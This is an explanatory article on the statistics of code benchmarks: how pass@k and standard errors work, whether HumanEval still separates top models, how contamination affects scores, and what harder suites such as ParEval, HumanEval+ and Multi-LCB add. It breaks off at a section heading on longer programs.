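# Do HumanEval-style benchmarks still tell code models apart, and what do parallel-programming suites add?

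## How a code benchmark is scored and when a difference in scores is real

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks whose answers are marked automatically. Researchers give each task to a language model (an AI system that writes text and code), run the program it writes, and report the share of programs that work. The best known is HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks that OpenAI released in 2021. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks on which the top systems now get almost identical scores. Researchers have therefore turned to harder sets, such as ParEval, which has 420 tasks in parallel and scientific code.

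A harder set gives lower scores. It does not follow that it tells models apart any better, and seeing why takes some statistics.

### From one task to a score

HumanEval task 9 is typical. The model receives the first line of a Python function, `def rolling_max(numbers: List[int]) -> List[int]:`, a one-sentence description asking for the largest number seen so far at each point in a list, and one worked example, in which [1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4]. It must write the body of the function without seeing the tests. OpenAI's dataset page lists four tests for this task: an empty list, a rising list, a falling list, and a list with a sudden 100 in it. A program passes only if it gets all four right. Benchmarks built from tasks like this one are called function-level benchmarks.

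HumanEval scores a program by running tests, 7.7 per task on average, rather than by comparing its text with a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced the benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, point out that many different programs do the same job, and a text comparison penalises most of them. When they scored their own model's programs by textual similarity to the reference solutions, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

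A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The standard measure is therefore pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes all the tests, averaged over tasks. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes.

One could estimate pass@5 by drawing five programs per task and counting the tasks with at least one success, but that estimate is noisy. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number of programs, N, count the correct ones, c, and compute for each task

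pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one. Suppose a model writes 20 programs for a task and 5 pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. For k = 5 there are 15,504 possible groups of five, of which 3,003 consist entirely of failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 0.19, or about 0.81.

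Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k directly from the fraction of programs that pass gives too low a value on average, and that some of this bias remains even when N is more than five times k. If a quarter of the 20 programs pass, for example, this method puts pass@5 at 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76. It treats the five attempts as draws with replacement from the 20 programs, so it can pick the same failure twice. The formula with combinations is unbiased. If each attempt works with probability p, all the attempts in any particular group of k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the share of all-failing groups is also (1 − p)^k on average.

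The formula needs at least k programs per task, and OpenAI's test harness for the benchmark, *human eval*, does not report pass@k when there are fewer. The harness runs each program and marks it as passed, failed or timed out. Its example run draws 200 programs for each task, 32,800 in all.

Pass@k should also be estimated for each task first and then averaged across tasks. Chen and colleagues show three sample tasks that their 12-billion-parameter model, Codex, solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Its average pass@1 on the three is 0.36. Putting that average into the shortcut gives a pass@10 of 0.99. The correct figure is about 0.63, because ten attempts make success almost certain on the easiest task but still unlikely on the hardest.

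A score depends partly on settings that the number alone doesn't show. One is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. Two published scores at different temperatures therefore measure slightly different things.

### The gap and its noise

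A benchmark's discriminative power is how reliably it distinguishes two given models, measured as the gap between their scores relative to the noise in that gap. A three-point gap may therefore be decisive on one benchmark but uninformative on a noisier one.

Where does the noise come from, if the tasks are fixed? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger population of tasks that the benchmark's makers might have written. Nobody cares whether a model can write these 164 functions in particular. The interest is in its skill at writing functions of this kind, and another 164 would have given a somewhat different score. If a model's score is p on n independent tasks, one attempt each, the typical size of that chance error is the standard error:

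SE = √( p(1−p) / n )

At a score of 0.95 on HumanEval's 164 tasks this comes to 1.7 percentage points. A comparison of two models brings in the errors of both, which makes the standard error of the gap √2 times as large, or 2.4 points. By the usual convention a gap is significant at the 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. So two models that score around 0.95 must differ by about 4.7 points, or eight tasks, before this test separates them. A model at 95% fails only eight tasks in the first place. (The formula is also at its roughest up there, where everything hangs on a handful of failures.)

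For a harder, smaller benchmark with 60 tasks and a score of 0.6, the same arithmetic gives 17.5 points. The figure is larger because p(1−p) is highest in the middle of the scale and because n is smaller. Such a benchmark can still separate models better than HumanEval does, but only if it spreads their scores nearly four times as far apart.

Those thresholds also understate how large a true gap must be to be detected reliably. If the true gap between two models were exactly 4.7 points, the observed gap would fall below the threshold about half the time by chance. To be detected in four experiments out of five, a true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors wide, which is 6.7 points in the HumanEval case. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap with that reliability takes 969 questions under fairly favourable assumptions. He suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions,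 about six times as many as HumanEval has.

### Same tasks, sharper comparison

All of this treats the two scores as if they came from separate exams. They usually come from the same one, and that helps a good deal. Suppose one student gets 50% on this year's exam and another got 60% on last year's. Perhaps last year's questions were easier. If both sat the same paper, that explanation drops out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses this comparison to explain paired analysis, in which one takes the difference between the models task by task and then asks how much those differences vary. In symbols,

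Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive whenever tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. This is usually true of language models, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods.

Pairing two models' results by task can make the comparison more precise. In a worked example, model A solves 156 of HumanEval's 164 tasks and model B solves 153, a gap of 1.8 percentage points. Only A solves five of the tasks, only B solves two, and the models agree on the other 157. The standard error of the gap is 2.6 points without pairing and 1.6 points with it, so the difference is not significant either way.

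The sign test reaches the same conclusion with a simpler calculation. It ignores every task on which the models agree and checks whether the seven disagreements are consistent with fair coin tosses. Seven fair tosses give five or more heads with probability 29/128. The split could equally have favored B, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, about 0.45. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven almost half the time.

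On an easy benchmark, the same test can't detect an improvement over a model that already scores near the top. Five wins and no losses give p = 0.06, and six wins and no losses give p = 0.03, so a model needs at least six wins to be significantly better at the 0.05 level. Once a model solves 159 of the 164 tasks, a rival can win on only the remaining five, so it can't be significantly better on single attempts even if it solves everything.

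Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models across many benchmarks. He finds that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a gap is about as large as the standard error of one model's score, rather than √2 times as large, as it would be without pairing. For HumanEval at a score of 0.5, he puts the smallest significant gap at 11 points unpaired and 8 points paired. If each model also makes many attempts at every task and the analyst averages them, the figure drops to between 2 and 4 points, though this averaging is easy to do wrongly.

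### Twenty attempts are not twenty tasks

Wang separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise is the variation between a model's answers to the same task, while data noise comes from the choice of tasks. More attempts at each task reduce prediction noise but not data noise.

Miller considers an idealised case in which a model's chances of solving each task are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 60 such tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error of the model's score is 6.5 points. Twenty attempts per task reduce it to 3.9, and infinitely many would reduce it only to 3.7. An analyst who treated the 1,200 programs from twenty attempts per task as if each came from a different task would report 1.4, which is too small by a factor of almost three. More attempts measure performance on these 60 tasks more precisely, but they don't correct for the possibility that the tasks happen to suit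 one of the models being compared.

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) makes this mistake when it compares ways of prompting a model on 154 tasks from a version of HumanEval in the programming language Gleam, with ten attempts at each task. It applies McNemar's test, a close relative of the sign test, to all 1,540 pairs of values. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but attempts at the same task are not, so the p-values will tend to be too small. Averaging the attempts within each task first, then comparing the 154 averages, would fix this.

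The spread of scores from repeated runs of a whole benchmark reflects prediction noise but not data noise.

Variants of one problem raise the same difficulty in a milder form. ParEval's 420 tasks are 60 problems, each in seven versions for different programming systems, and a model that does not understand a problem is likely to fail several of its versions. At a score of 0.6, the unpaired threshold would be 17.5 points for 60 independent tasks and 6.6 for 420. The right figure is between these and depends on how strongly results on the versions are correlated. Miller's clustered standard error estimates it from the data. In his example from MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics questions in several languages, the standard error was 0.86 points when he treated each translation as a separate question and 1.62 when he grouped the translations of each question.

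An alternative is to resample whole problems, with all their variants attached, and measure how much the result changes. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the speed of their code, does this because solutions to one problem in different languages are correlated. One of its two competitions has only 10 problems, so statistical tests on it have little power. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers the same procedure for repeated attempts at a problem. Reworded prompts also need this procedure because paraphrases of one question are not independent, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples entire questions for this reason.

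Comparing many models on a leaderboard also raises the chance of a false positive. Eight models make 28 pairs, so even if all eight were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce one or two "significant" differences on average. *PerfArena*, with 78 pairs, uses Holm's correction, which applies a much stricter threshold to the pair with the smallest p-value and loosens it step by step for the rest. Another option is to test first whether the models differ at all. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does this with an analysis of variance that reduces to the ordinary paired test when there are only two models.

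### Hard, discriminating, valid

Difficulty affects how high models score on a benchmark, but the benchmark discriminates between them only if their scores differ by more than chance would explain. In a paired comparison, a task contributes to the gap between two models only if one passes it and the other fails, so a test that every model passes or every model fails can't separate them. Adding tasks far beyond every model's reach lowers all the scores and leaves the ranking as uncertain as before.

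Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated or stagnant when no statistical test can tell its top models apart. On a saturated benchmark, those models score close to the highest level the benchmark allows, while on a stagnant one they score far below it. A stagnant benchmark may become useful again when a better kind of model arrives, but a saturated one has little room left for higher scores.

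Akhtar and colleagues also turn the idea into an index. The index divides the gap between the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap, and rises towards 1 as this ratio falls towards zero. They deliberately inflate the standard error to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, using the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, so HumanEval's 164 tasks count as about 13. That is defensible for ranking 60 benchmarks by how saturated they are, but it makes the index unsuitable as a significance test for two particular models.

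Making tasks harder does not generally make up for having few of them. If a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object to a sample size of one. But Wang argues that such a problem yields no information when models fail to solve it, as they usually do. Once models begin to solve some of the tasks, the ordinary statistics apply, and a benchmark of a hundred very hard tasks is as noisy as any other benchmark of a hundred.

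A benchmark is valid if its score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. It can separate two models with great confidence and still measure the wrong thing, such as which of them has seen the answers before. Weak tests also threaten validity. In the running-maximum problem discussed earlier, a program that starts its record of the largest number at 0 passes all four of HumanEval's tests because none of them contains a negative number, but it wrongly returns [0, 0] when given [−3, −1]. Validity also determines what a full score means. Akhtar and colleagues remark that if a saturated benchmark was valid, its task can be regarded as solved.

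### Parallel code, by way of a prefix sum

The tasks so far are sequential, meaning the program does one thing after another. A parallel program divides the work into parts that run at the same time, usually to finish sooner. Each part is a thread, a stream of instructions that shares memory with the other threads.

A prefix sum replaces every number in a list with the total so far, so [1, 7, 4, 6, 6, 2] becomes [1, 8, 12, 18, 24, 26]. A sequential loop does this easily by adding each number to the previous total. If a programmer instead gives each position its own thread, the result may be wrong. The thread for the fourth position needs the third total, 12. If it reads that total before the third thread has written it, it may read 0 and produce 6 instead of 18. On another run, the threads may finish in the right order and produce the correct answer. This is a race condition, a bug in which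 the result depends on the order in which threads read and write shared data.

In the correct method, one thread computes the running totals of the first half, [1, 7, 4], and gets [1, 8, 12], while another does the same for the second half, [6, 6, 2], and gets [6, 12, 14]. Each thread then waits for the other to finish. The first half's total is 12, so the second thread adds 12 to each of its results and gets [18, 24, 26].

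Waiting can also cause a deadlock, in which two threads each wait for something that only the other can supply, so neither can continue.

HumanEval's running maximum task belongs to a family of computations called scans. *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?* (Nichols, Davis and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ParEval, includes a similar task that asks the model to write parallel code for a running minimum. In Python the task takes a few lines and one obvious loop, but the programmer can't use that loop in a parallel version.

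How the threads start, share data and wait depends on the execution model, the system through which the parallel code runs. Four names recur:

- OpenMP lets a programmer mark loops in ordinary C, C++ or Fortran code, and the compiler spreads them over threads that share one memory.
- MPI, the Message Passing Interface, connects separate processes, often on separate machines, which keep their own memory and exchange data by sending messages.
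- CUDA is Nvidia's system for running code on its graphics processors (GPUs), typically with thousands of threads at once.
- Kokkos is a C++ library that lets the same source code run on ordinary processors or on GPUs.

Race conditions in parallel programs are harder to detect than deadlocks, which a time limit catches because the program never finishes. On a small input, such as a list of six numbers, the threads may finish in the right order every time, so a harness that runs the program once on that input can mark it as correct despite the race condition.

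## HumanEval: from 29% to near the ceiling

OpenAI built HumanEval in 2021 to test whether a language model could turn a short English description into a working Python function. The problems involve no threads, waiting or shared memory. OpenAI mainly wanted to test Codex, a GPT model it had trained further on public code from GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. A separate version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers.

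### Why OpenAI wrote its own problems

To train Codex, Chen and colleagues collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories (project folders) in May 2020 and kept 159 gigabytes after filtering. That data may well have included solutions to any well-known exercise. For example, more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces, and those problems made up part of APPS, another code benchmark of the time. A high score on them might only reflect memorized solutions.

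So the team wrote 164 problems by hand, some of them comparable to simple software interview questions. The three sample tasks from the pass@k example vary widely in difficulty for the largest Codex model, which has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The easy one, which Codex nearly always solved, is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list. The middle one is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The hardest, which Codex solved about once in 200 attempts, is to write a function that unscrambles a string, given the function that scrambled it by rotating each group of three characters.

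Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in the full set with a single attempt. GPT-3, the general-purpose model that came before it, solved none, and GPT-J, an openly available model half the size of Codex, solved 11.4%. The 17-point gap between GPT-J and Codex is about four standard errors, even without pairing. Scores also rose smoothly with size among the Codex models, and the one with 300 million parameters scored 13.2%. Codex-S, a variant trained further on correct, self-contained functions, reached 37.7%. Its lead over plain Codex is less clear. The gap is 1.7 standard errors by the one-attempt formula, though the true noise is somewhat smaller because the team drew 200 programs for each task.

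In 2021, Codex solved 70.2% of HumanEval's problems at least once when given 100 attempts at each. Later models could therefore raise the single-attempt score by about 40 points just by reliably solving the problems that Codex solved occasionally.

### The climb, and where it flattened

Laboratories publish HumanEval scores one model at a time, under their own settings, so the overall rise is easiest to see on websites that collect the scores. CodeSOTA keeps a timeline of them, and LLM Reference keeps a ranked list. Both are second-hand sources, and LLM Reference lists the test harness as "not recorded" for several of its high scorers. The 2026 entry below is more reliable than most because LLM Reference quotes it from the model card, the document the developer published to describe the model.

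| Date | Model | Pass@1 (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 11.4 | Chen and colleagues |
| 2021 | Codex (12 billion) | 28.8 | Chen and colleagues |
| 2021 | Codex-S (12 billion) | 37.7 | Chen and colleagues |
| December 2024 | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 88.4 | CodeSOTA |
| April 2025 | Granite 3.3 (8 billion) | 89.7 | CodeSOTA |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 93.4 | CodeSOTA |
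| September 2025 | Kimi K2 0905 | 94.5 | CodeSOTA |
| March 2026 | Sarvam-30B | 92.1 | LLM Reference |

By late 2024 the record on CodeSOTA's timeline was 93.7%, some 65 points above Codex. The highest score the site marks as verified is 94.5%, which a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI reached about a year later. One HumanEval task is worth 0.6 points, so that gain of 0.8 points is little more than one task. On LLM Reference's list, four consecutive models score between 92.7% and 93.0%, a difference of half a task.

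The most telling row is Granite 3.3, a small IBM model with 8 billion parameters that scores 4.8 points below the verified record. At these scores, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 5.8 points to separate two models, so it can't separate these. A paired comparison might just do so, but it requires both models' results on each task, and a leaderboard gives only the totals.

CodeSOTA also lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 99%, under a heading for models that approach or claim that score. The gap between 94.5% and 99% is about seven tasks, and seven wins with no losses would be significant on a sign test (p = 0.02). HumanEval could therefore still have separated these two models if both scores came from one harness. But the scores on such lists come from many harnesses, and some HumanEval tasks are faulty, so the last few points are the least trustworthy part of the scale.

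*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) appears to disagree that the climb is over. It fits growth curves to the best score on each of several benchmarks from 2020 to 2025. For HumanEval, the best fit is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 104%, which the paper interprets as "no saturation yet", although no model can score above 100%. The fit rests on ten points and is only slightly better than a straight line (34.7 against 37.0 on AIC, a measure of fit on which lower is better). The curve also follows only the best scores, so it shows how fast the record is moving but not whether the second, third and fourth models can be told apart from the first.

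CodeSOTA calls HumanEval "retired as a meaningful differentiator", but there is better evidence that developers have stopped reporting other benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the developers of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models give no score for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Indian models get their strongest results on those two benchmarks. The paper warns that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, since a developer may leave a benchmark out to save money or to present a model in the best light. The same caution applies to HumanEval. Sarvam AI, an Indian company, still publishes its HumanEval score, which is a favourable 92.1%.

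### Putting a number on saturation

The saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues propose puts a number on how closely the top models bunch together. With s₁ for the best model's score and s₅ for the fifth-best model's, the formula is:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √( [ s₁(1−s₁) + s₅(1−s₅) ] / √n )

The study deliberately inflates the noise, as mentioned earlier, by using √n where the ordinary standard error has n. It classes a benchmark's saturation as very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01, and very low below that.

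If the best model on HumanEval scores 0.96 and the fifth scores 0.93, using the square root of 164 (12.8) as the task count gives a standard error of 0.090. R is then 0.03/0.090, or 0.33, and S is 0.89, at the upper edge of "high". With the same scores but the full 164 tasks, the standard error drops to 0.025, R rises to 1.19, and S falls to 0.24, which counts as "low".

The same thing happens with MATH-500. Akhtar and colleagues give it an index of 0.92, "very high", but the figure would be 0.14, "low", if the formula used all 500 tasks. For benchmarks of equal size, using all the tasks lowers every index but leaves their order unchanged. The index is therefore a fair guide to which of two such benchmarks is more saturated, but a poor guide to whether either one is saturated.

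Neither version of the index agrees with an ordinary significance test. With the full n, it gives "low saturation" to a benchmark whose first and fifth models are only 1.19 standard errors apart, well short of the 1.96 required for significance. The square-root version corrects for this on small benchmarks but overcorrects on large ones. LiveCodeBench, a regularly extended collection of contest problems, has 1,000 tasks in the study and a gap of 3.9 points. Its index of 0.77 counts as "high" saturation, yet by the ordinary formula the gap is 2.9 standard errors, easily enough to distinguish the two models.

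The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the ceiling, which is half of the definition of saturation, because it treats the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers refresh its questions regularly, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, which is stagnation in the study's own terms.

HumanEval is not among the five benchmarks that the study's appendix works through in detail, but the scores above are consistent with the study's description of it as saturated. If the leader scores around 96% and fifth place is no more than three points behind, the index is at least 0.89.

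### What sixty benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of which they found in 61 model reports that developers issued between January 2022 and November 2025. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, its size and whether the questions were public. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60, and very high on 14 of those. The full-n version of the formula can only lower the index, so the figure of 29 is best read as a count under one deliberately cautious assumption about noise.

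In a regression that included all the benchmark properties studied, age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The age effect was modest. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the age trend on its own was not statistically significant. Citation counts had no significant association with saturation after adjusting for age.

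Larger benchmarks were less saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues take this as a sign that resolution matters. It does, but some of the association is arithmetic. For any given pair of scores, a larger benchmark size n makes the standard error smaller and therefore the index lower. HumanEval is now more than five years old and has only 164 tasks, so both its age and its size are associated with greater saturation.

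Most surprisingly, the study finds no detectable difference in how long public and private benchmarks last, even though developers can't train on questions they have never seen. Akhtar and colleagues' conference slides list private test sets under "Myth Busting", which is too strong. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything short of an enormous effect. Secrecy could be useless, or it could help quite a lot.

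### Contamination

Private test sets are meant to prevent contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data. OpenAI tried to avoid it in HumanEval by writing new problems by hand, though Chen and colleagues conceded at the time that this did not guarantee the problems were novel. This protection was bound to weaken once OpenAI published HumanEval on GitHub with a working solution to every task, because model developers collect training code from GitHub.

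Memorising tasks raises a model's score, but the effect on comparisons between models depends on which models have seen which tasks. Suppose two models would solve 80% and 70% of HumanEval's tasks by skill alone. The gap of 10 points is 2.1 standard errors, just enough for significance. If each model has memorised the same randomly chosen half of the tasks, both get that half right, and their scores rise to 90% and 85%. The gap shrinks to 5 points, or 1.4 standard errors, so the benchmark no longer separates the two models even though their skills differ as much as before.

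Contamination can also create a false difference between models. If the weaker model alone has memorised half of the tasks, it scores 85%, above the stronger model's 80%. Neither more attempts per task nor pairing would reveal the problem, since both only make the measurement more precise.

There is strong evidence that models have been exposed to benchmark data in general. Akhtar and colleagues cite Balloccu and others, who estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples, and Deng and others, who found that GPT-4 and Claude filled gaps in benchmark questions more accurately than one would expect of models that had never seen them. Neither result is specific to HumanEval. The case that HumanEval is contaminated rests mainly on opportunity, since its answers have been public since 2021 in the same place code models get their training data. Some contamination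 is therefore likely, but its effect on any particular score is unknown, so a model that scores 94% may have done so through skill, memory or both.

Contamination isn't necessarily the main reason scores bunch together. Developers who test every new model on the same benchmark tend to keep changes that raise the score, which can bring models closer together even if no answers leak. Akhtar and colleagues favour an explanation along these lines, but grant that their data can't identify the cause. Updating a benchmark's questions may not be enough to tell models apart. LiveBench does this regularly to limit contamination, yet its top five models are within 1.1 points of one another, a gap of only 0.6 standard errors even by the ordinary formula.

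### Where it still works

Everything so far concerns models near the top of the scale. The unpaired test can still distinguish a model that scores 95% from any model that scores about 89% or less, and many models score that low. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI evaluation, similarly concludes that a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter but is unreliable for ranking models with close scores.

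HumanEval is now most clearly useful in the early stages of building a model. Developers first train a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Many newer tests require a model that has also been taught to follow instructions or hold a conversation, but HumanEval works on a base model because each prompt is an unfinished piece of code that the model only has to continue.

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-LLM*, trained a base model with 3 billion parameters from scratch and published the whole process. Every 5,000 training steps, they tested it on 19 benchmarks, including three for code, which were HumanEval, EvalPlus (HumanEval's problems with more tests) and MBPP (another set of short Python tasks). General-knowledge scores levelled off within the first trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text. Code scores kept rising through all six trillion tokens of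 the first stage, and rose faster once the team increased the share of code and science in the mixture. These results helped persuade the team to change the mixture in stages during training, a decision that a benchmark on which every checkpoint scored 95% could not have informed.

Even here, small differences may be noise. The finished model averages 55.99 on the three code benchmarks, and the open 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 averages 54.42. At a score of 55%, HumanEval alone has a standard error of 3.9 points, so a lead of 1.6 on an average that counts HumanEval's problems twice is well within the noise. Qin and colleagues sensibly describe the two models as matching. They had each model always choose its most probable next token, which removes the randomness between attempts but leaves the noise from the choice of tasks.

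A two-point rise between neighbouring checkpoints means little for the same reason, but a steady rise over dozens of checkpoints is hard to explain by chance. Memorisation could still account for part of it, since this model's training data included 187 billion tokens of code that the team had crawled from GitHub. A rising HumanEval curve is stronger evidence of improvement when developers have first filtered the benchmark's tasks out of the training data.

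### Retire it or keep it?

The argument for retirement is that people keep reading meaning into scores that have none. A model that moves from 93.3% to 94.5% has gained two tasks, and an announcement can present this as a new record. Akhtar and colleagues also worry that regulators' official lists of benchmarks may change more slowly than the benchmarks become outdated. They consider a saturated benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about what models can do has been settled. HumanEval arguably fits that description.

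Replacing HumanEval with a harder benchmark doesn't solve the problem permanently. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) examines SWE-bench, a far harder benchmark that tests whether models can fix real problems reported in software projects. The top five models on SWE-bench are within 1.3 points of one another, while the same five differ by 9.1 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are raw spreads without standard errors, so they don't establish which benchmark separates models better, but they do suggest that a hard coding test, like an easy one, can stop separating the top models within a few years.

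The argument for keeping a saturated benchmark is that it can measure more than accuracy. The best worked example is CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the papers' code. Its creators declared it solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. They had just published results for Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, when the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that it did far better with a different scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). Correcting some grading errors raised the score further. Since the model hadn't changed, the earlier, unsaturated score had partly measured the scaffold and the grading.

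Research on the benchmark continued in 2026, after accuracy had stopped being informative. Strong agents had exposed shortcuts in the tasks that were hard to foresee with weaker ones, which led to a corrected version. That version is still useful for measuring efficiency, reliability, and how much the model and the scaffold each contribute to a result. In a small randomised experiment, people who reproduced papers with an agent's help were about twice as fast as people who worked alone. The true speedup was probably larger, because a fifth of the unaided attempts hit the time limit before they were finished.

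Some of this carries over to HumanEval. Two models can both have a pass@1 of 95% but differ in reliability. One might solve 156 tasks every time and always fail the same eight, while the other has a 5% chance of failing any task on each attempt. If they have to write ten correct programs in a row, the first model still succeeds on 95% of the tasks, but the second succeeds on only 60% (0.95¹⁰). Most users would want to know which model they had, and they can't tell from pass@1. But HumanEval has no scaffold worth studying, and its tasks of a few lines leave little room for a human and an agent to work together, so there is less left to learn from it than from CORE-Bench.

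A more ambitious proposal is to look at how models solve the easy tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts of correct solutions can be used to predict which models would do better on harder problems. The researchers took benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity and picked out the items that the three best models of the previous six months had all solved. A language model judge then compared models two at a time, using only correct transcripts from those items. From these comparisons, the researchers predicted how 16 newer models would do on the remaining, harder items.

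The squared error of the predictions was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the transcripts or having the judge grade them one at a time, did not significantly beat the baseline. In coding, the useful information was in the model's written reasoning. Removing it raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62, while removing the record of the tools the model had used made no difference.

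The baseline makes the method look better than it is, though, because it predicts that every new model will be exactly as capable as the average model of the previous half-year, and new models are usually better. A baseline that added the normal rate of progress would have been harder to beat. The method also failed when it would have been most useful, in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and judges from late 2024 underestimated them. For coding, the evidence covers only two half-years and comes from benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where a transcript may record a long series of steps. A correct answer to a HumanEval task can be a single line, and if two models both write it, a judge may have nothing to compare unless their reasoning is available too.

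## Attempts to make sequential code benchmarks separate models again

To recover the differences between models that HumanEval no longer shows, researchers have added tests, collected newer problems, asked for longer programs and moved into specialist subjects. These changes usually lower scores, but they don't always widen the gaps between models.

### More tests for the same problems

The simplest fix is to keep the existing problems and add test cases. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, did this for HumanEval and MBPP, producing HumanEval+ and MBPP+. According to *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), HumanEval+ has about 80 times as many test cases as HumanEval. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liu and others, who built EvalPlus, found that HumanEval's tests had missed many incorrect programs, and that the added tests lowered pass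 rates substantially and changed how the models ranked.

Extra tests can only turn passes into failures, so they widen the gap between two models only if the weaker one had more incorrect programs that passed the original tests. In the earlier example, two models solve 156 and 153 of the 164 tasks, a gap of 0.7 standard errors without pairing. If stricter tests reject five of the first model's programs and twelve of the second's, the gap grows from three tasks to ten, or 1.8 standard errors. If they reject ten from each, the gap is still three tasks, but its standard error rises from 2.6 to 3.6 percentage points because both scores are closer to 50%, so the benchmark separates the models less well than before.

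The change in ranking is evidence that HumanEval's old order partly reflected incorrect solutions that passed its tests, so HumanEval+ is the more valid test. But it isn't evidence that HumanEval+ separates models better, since models with nearly equal scores can swap places over two or three tasks. HumanEval+ still has only 164 problems, so the data noise remains.

### Newer problems

LiveCodeBench addresses contamination by collecting problems from three programming-contest sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and recording when each one appeared, so that evaluators can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) plotted the scores of ten strong models month by month and found that the dates mattered, as scores were higher on older problems and dropped in steps around the models' training cutoffs.

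Using only recent problems removes a bias but makes scores noisier, because the sample is smaller. The full collection has 1,055 problems, enough to separate two models that score around 70% if they differ by 3.9 points. If only 150 of the problems are recent enough to use, the models must differ by 10.4 points.

Multi-LCB, the multi-language version, tests whether models can write the same programs in twelve programming languages. One set of tests works for all the languages because every program reads its input as plain text and prints its answer. Ivanova and colleagues ran 24 openly available models ten times each on problems from February to May 2025.

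The extra languages separate some models that score about the same on Python. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scores 64.4% on Python, and the smaller Qwen3-30B-Thinking, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 64.0%. Averaged over all twelve languages, the Nvidia model scores 22.7% and the Alibaba model 53.2%. In Rust, the Nvidia model scores 2.8%.

Averaging over twelve languages changed the order of the top models but did not widen the gaps between them. The best three score 74.0%, 71.1% and 66.3% on Python, a range of 7.7 points, while their twelve-language averages are within 4.7 points of each other. Qwen3-235B-Thinking leads on Python but falls behind OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the average, mainly because it is much weaker in languages such as Rust (47.7% against 70.5%) and Ruby.

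Ivanova and colleagues give each score a plus-or-minus figure, typically two to four points, that covers prediction noise but not data noise. Reasoning effort also affects scores. GPT-OSS-120B scores 71.1% on Python at medium effort and 56.0% at low effort, a bigger difference than the one between the first- and third-ranked models.

Ivanova and colleagues carefully repeated the original Python benchmark, and their scores differed from published ones by about three points on average and by as many as eight in a few cases. The rank order also changed slightly, although they describe it as consistent. Of the eight models in their most recent comparison, Qwen3-235B is seventh on the published scores and fifth on theirs.

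### Longer programs

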